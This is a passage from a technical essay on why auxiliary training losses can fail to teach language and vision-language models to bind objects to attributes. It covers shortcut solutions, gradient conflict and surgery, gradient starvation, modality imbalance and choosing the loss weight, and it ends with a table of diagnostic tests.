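Even when an auxiliary target depends on the right information, a model may have an easier way to predict it. The best-studied example in language models is the original BERT, which was trained on text both to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage followed another or came from a different document. Passages from the same document tend to share words, so a model can often judge correctly from word overlap without understanding either passage.

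Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, compared this task with 13 others. They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens with masked-word prediction and one auxiliary task at a time, then fine-tuned it on eight language tasks. The table gives some of the average scores, along with the scores on RTE, a small question set that tests whether one text follows logically from another.

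| Auxiliary task | Average | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| Does the second passage follow the first? | 77.5 | 58.1 |
| Are two adjacent passages in the right order? | 79.1 | 66.1 |
| Does the second passage come before, after or from elsewhere? | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| How distinctive is each word of its document? | 79.4 | 63.2 |
| Which passage in the batch comes next? | 80.3 | 63.5 |

BERT did worse with next-sentence prediction than with no auxiliary task. Predicting the order of two adjacent passages worked better, and word overlap can't solve that task because the overlap is the same in either order. The standard deviation between training runs was at most about 0.27 points, so the task's 1.6-point advantage over next-sentence prediction is unlikely to be chance, but its 0.3-point advantage over no auxiliary task could be.

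The shallow solution is only part of the explanation. Next-sentence prediction also requires cutting the input in two, often into unrelated halves. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz trained a third model on the same divided inputs without the auxiliary loss, and its performance dropped clearly. Adding the loss helped on inference tasks, mainly early in training, but not on other tasks. Much of the damage therefore came from how the task arranged the data. The most successful task in the table may also have had a shallow solution. If the other passages in a batch came from different documents, a model could often find the next passage by its topic. Better general scores don't show that a model found the intended solution, since a shallow task can apparently improve them too.

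A model can meet a grounding loss by matching lists of features, much as it can use word overlap to meet a text-based loss. As with LexiContrastive Grounding, it can match a caption to its picture by detecting a cube if none of the wrong pictures contains one. If the auxiliary loss falls quickly but the head still does no better than chance on scenes with the colours exchanged, the model may be taking this shortcut. As in the sentence-order task, the remedy is to use wrong answers that share everything except the relation the model is supposed to learn. For a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, the wrong answer would be a blue cube and a red ball.

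### Solutions that the text never reads

Even a target that requires binding can be met in a part of the network that doesn't contribute to the text. An auxiliary head with many parameters may do the binding itself. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides a language model into blocks and trains them with separate losses. One version gives each auxiliary head a full Transformer block with its own attention, and discards the heads after training. These heads predict ordinary tokens, so the paper isn't evidence about binding, but a grounding loss could use the same design.

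Suppose the main network records that "cube" is the first object, "ball" the second, "red" the first colour and "blue" the second. A head with attention can match the first object to the first colour and output that the cube is red. The main network never has to do this matching, so it is lost when the researchers discard the head. A linear head can do less of the matching, since it can only read what is already linearly available in the vectors. Comparing the two kinds of head would show how much of the matching happens in the attention head.

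The lens loss may have had a similar problem, since it made LLaVA-1.5's maps of described objects much more accurate but hardly improved the boxes it wrote. Researchers can reduce this risk by having the auxiliary task train something the model uses to produce its text. The KL attention loss of Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trains attention weights that the model uses to answer. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, the predicted concept feeds into the vector from which the model predicts the next token, and the next-token loss updates both the concept path and the token path. The concept is shifted so that the model never receives one computed from the tokens it is about to predict, which would leak them. This design lets the model use the concept when predicting text but doesn't force it to. If the token path can make nearly the same prediction alone, training may leave the concept with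 little influence, as can happen when a residual channel bypasses labelled concepts.

### Weak and conflicting gradients

A third possibility is that the auxiliary loss never changes the shared parameters enough. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A small step that lowers one loss then raises the other, at least to a first approximation. They compare the gradients' sizes with

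Φ = 2 ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

which is 1 when the sizes are equal and approaches 0 as they diverge. In their account, conflict alone isn't harmful, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. It becomes harmful when one gradient is much larger and the loss also curves sharply. A training step then overestimates the improvement on the dominant task and underestimates the damage to the other.

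Suppose the main loss has gradient g₁ = (10, 0) on two shared parameters and the auxiliary loss has g₂ = (−1, 1). The cosine is −0.71 and Φ is 0.28. With weight λ, the combined gradient is (10 − λ, λ). For a small step against it, the rates at which the two losses fall are

main loss: 10 (10 − λ)
auxiliary loss: 2λ − 10

With λ = 1, the main loss falls and the auxiliary loss rises, even though the training objective includes both. The auxiliary loss falls only if λ is above 5, and the main loss falls only if λ is below 10. Changing λ scales the auxiliary gradient but doesn't change its direction, so it can correct an imbalance between the two losses but can't remove the conflict between their gradients.

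Yu and colleagues remove the conflict by subtracting from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and likewise for g₂. In the example the new gradients are (5, 5) and (0, 1), and their sum is (5, 6). Both losses now fall at λ = 1, although the main loss falls at a rate of 50 instead of 90. The method improved results in image tasks and simulated robot control. With more than two losses, as in Conceptizer, the combined step can still conflict with one of them, a limitation that *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) addresses by projecting each gradient away from all the others at once. *Recon* (2023) found that gradient surgery only slightly reduced how often conflicts occurred during training, and sometimes increased it. Its alternative is to find the parameters with the most conflict and give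 each task its own copy.

Ghatkesar and Venkatesh (2025) try a similar separation in vision-language models. In *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors*, they train image positions to predict the features of a separate vision network, much as VIRAL does. They describe a tension between this loss and next-token prediction, because an image position has to represent its own patch while a text position has to predict what comes next. They also hide parts of the input text to make the model rely less on the preceding words. The table shows the effect of adding both changes to a LLaVA model with eight billion parameters. The first column of results is the next-token loss on text that depends heavily on images, and the others are accuracies on four kinds of spatial question.

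| Training | Text loss | Grids | Mazes | Maps | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.59 | 34.5% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| With image loss | 3.54 | 31.3% | 17.0% | 50.7% | 56.3% |
| With image loss and hidden text | 3.48 | 30.1% | 22.9% | 47.1% | 52.6% |

The image loss helped on maps and photographs but not on grids. When Ghatkesar and Venkatesh gave image and text positions separate weights, the text loss fell from 3.48 to 3.20, the largest drop from any single change. They take this as support for their view that the two objectives were competing for the same weights. But the separate weights also gave the model more parameters, which could have lowered the loss even if the objectives were not competing. Measuring the cosine between the gradients of the two losses, or adding the same number of parameters without separating image from text, would help distinguish these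 explanations.

Some conflicts come from the labels. For example, a box target might assign "red" to a cube because the description mentions a red ball beside it. Adjusting the gradients cannot fix this, because following the auxiliary loss would teach the wrong binding.

The main loss can also work against a solution that generalises. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) studies models that must combine facts through an intermediate entity. In every training run, it found lower final accuracy on unfamiliar combinations with the full next-token loss than with a loss on the answers alone. Where the context doesn't determine the next token, a model can lower its training loss by reproducing the exact frequencies in the training set, including accidental ones. The paper separates this part of the gradient from the part that leads towards the underlying probabilities. Whether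 the same happens to binding in large models is unknown, but the result is a reason to compare a grounding loss with leaving unpredictable tokens out of the main loss.

### When the easy feature comes first

Binding can also fail because the model learns something easier first. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this. In its main demonstration, light intensity indicated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The network learned to use the intensity and didn't learn less frequent features such as whiskers, though the pictures still contained them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example with points in a plane. When a small shift of the points made two classes separable by horizontal position alone, the network didn't use vertical position. Once it classified the examples correctly, they contributed little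 gradient for learning anything else.

The cubes show how much of the signal disappears. Let s be 1 when the cube is red and −1 when it is blue, and suppose the probability of "red" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Here a captures the usual colour and b the use of this particular scene. If y is 1 when the right answer is "red" and 0 otherwise, the signal for increasing b is the average of (y − p)s. Before training, a and b are zero, p is one half, and the signal is 0.5. Once the model has learned that 90% of cubes are red, p is 0.9 in every scene and the signal is

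0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

With a 99% association it falls to 0.02. The order of learning matters, because a model that had s available from the start would learn to use it immediately. In practice the network first has to find the cube and connect it to its colour, and by then it has usually learned the association. This fits the order that Wu and colleagues propose for Transformers, in which co-occurrence is learned early and richer features later, though their measurements don't establish it.

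The auxiliary loss has the same problem if 90% of its own labels for cubes are "red". A larger λ multiplies the remaining signal but doesn't restore the original proportion. Balancing the scenes does restore it, because knowing the usual colour then doesn't help, and the signal stays at 0.5 until the model starts to bind. Researchers who annotate only a few hundred scenes can choose a balanced set for the auxiliary loss and leave the main text as it is. The model would then keep its knowledge of usual colours for cases where it can't see the object.

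A network can also fail to learn from an entire modality. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that a simplified network trained jointly on several modalities learns only some of them, those that happen to best fit its random starting weights. A vision-language model normally starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, so text has an even greater advantage. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) trains one encoder on images, video and sound, and sums the gradients from all three before each update so that no single modality determines a step. A modality with much larger gradients could still dominate the sum.

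*When Language Overrules* (2025) looked for signs of this imbalance in current multimodal models. Text tokens received disproportionate attention compared with image, video, sound and time-series tokens, usually more so in deeper layers. Repeating the non-text tokens without adding information increased the imbalance, and compressing image tokens reduced it. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the measure compares attention per token. If the image keeps half of the attention while its tokens increase from 100 to 600, the attention per image token falls to a sixth of what it was. Replacing the image tests more directly what the answer depends on.

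Training can shift the balance from text towards the image. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* reports that when misleading text was added to a description, the model trained on selected tokens gave more attention to the image than standard LLaVA-1.5 did. Hiding parts of the text, as Ghatkesar and Venkatesh do, also makes the image more useful. But the choice of words to hide matters for binding, because if "cube" is missing from "the cube is", the model can't tell which object's colour to give.

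### Choosing λ

Increasing λ can strengthen a useful signal, but it can also make the model worse at predicting text. Zheng and Shani measured the effect on text prediction for Conceptizer by training the smallest Llama model with different weights on the concept loss.

| λ | Perplexity on all text | Cost in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.85 | – |
| 0.3 | 18.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 19.31 | 0.11 |
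| 1.0 | 19.71 | 0.14 |

More than half of the increase in the main loss was already present at λ = 0.3. Raising λ from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered perplexity on the words with concept targets from 455 to 357, so the model did learn more of what the concept loss rewards. But an increase of 0.11 bits per token is nearly fifty times the amount by which binding would reduce the main loss in the world of cubes and balls. A concept loss with true colour labels might raise the main loss less, since the right colour is also the right next word, whereas synonyms take probability away from the word that occurs.

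Giving the main loss too little weight is also risky. When Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz combined several tasks by switching between them, the average score was 79.4 if masked-word prediction took its turn with the others and 81.3 if it was part of every step. With a more elaborate schedule, the scores were 78.4 and 81.7. They also point out that the range of a loss's values depends on the form of the task, not its usefulness, so equal weights don't give the tasks equal influence.

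A sensible way to choose λ is to train with several values and measure accuracy on balanced scenes, using true and shuffled labels at each value. The best choice is the smallest λ that produces a clear difference between true and shuffled labels without much loss on ordinary text. If a larger λ improves the auxiliary head but never the text, more weight is unlikely to help. If the scene contributes nothing to the target, no value of λ gives the model an incentive to bind.

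Several of these problems can occur together, so the table lists the most likely cause of each symptom and a test that could confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The auxiliary loss stays low when the scene is missing or wrong | The text gives the target away | Compare predictors of the target with and without the scene |
| The auxiliary loss falls quickly, but the head fails when colours are exchanged | The task has a shallow solution | See how well a predictor does with only a list of features |
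| The head is right on balanced scenes, but the text is not | The text doesn't use what the head reads | Change what the head reads and check the next word |
| The auxiliary loss hardly falls, and the text is unaffected | The auxiliary gradient is too weak | Compare gradient sizes on shared parameters, then raise λ |
| One loss rises whenever the other falls | The gradients conflict, or some labels are wrong | Measure the cosine between gradients, then repeat with checked labels |
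| The loss on colour words stops near 0.469 bits | The model has learned only the usual colours | Continue training on balanced scenes |
| Shuffled labels help as much as true ones | The gain comes from association or from having any second loss | Add a model with random labels and one with no auxiliary loss |
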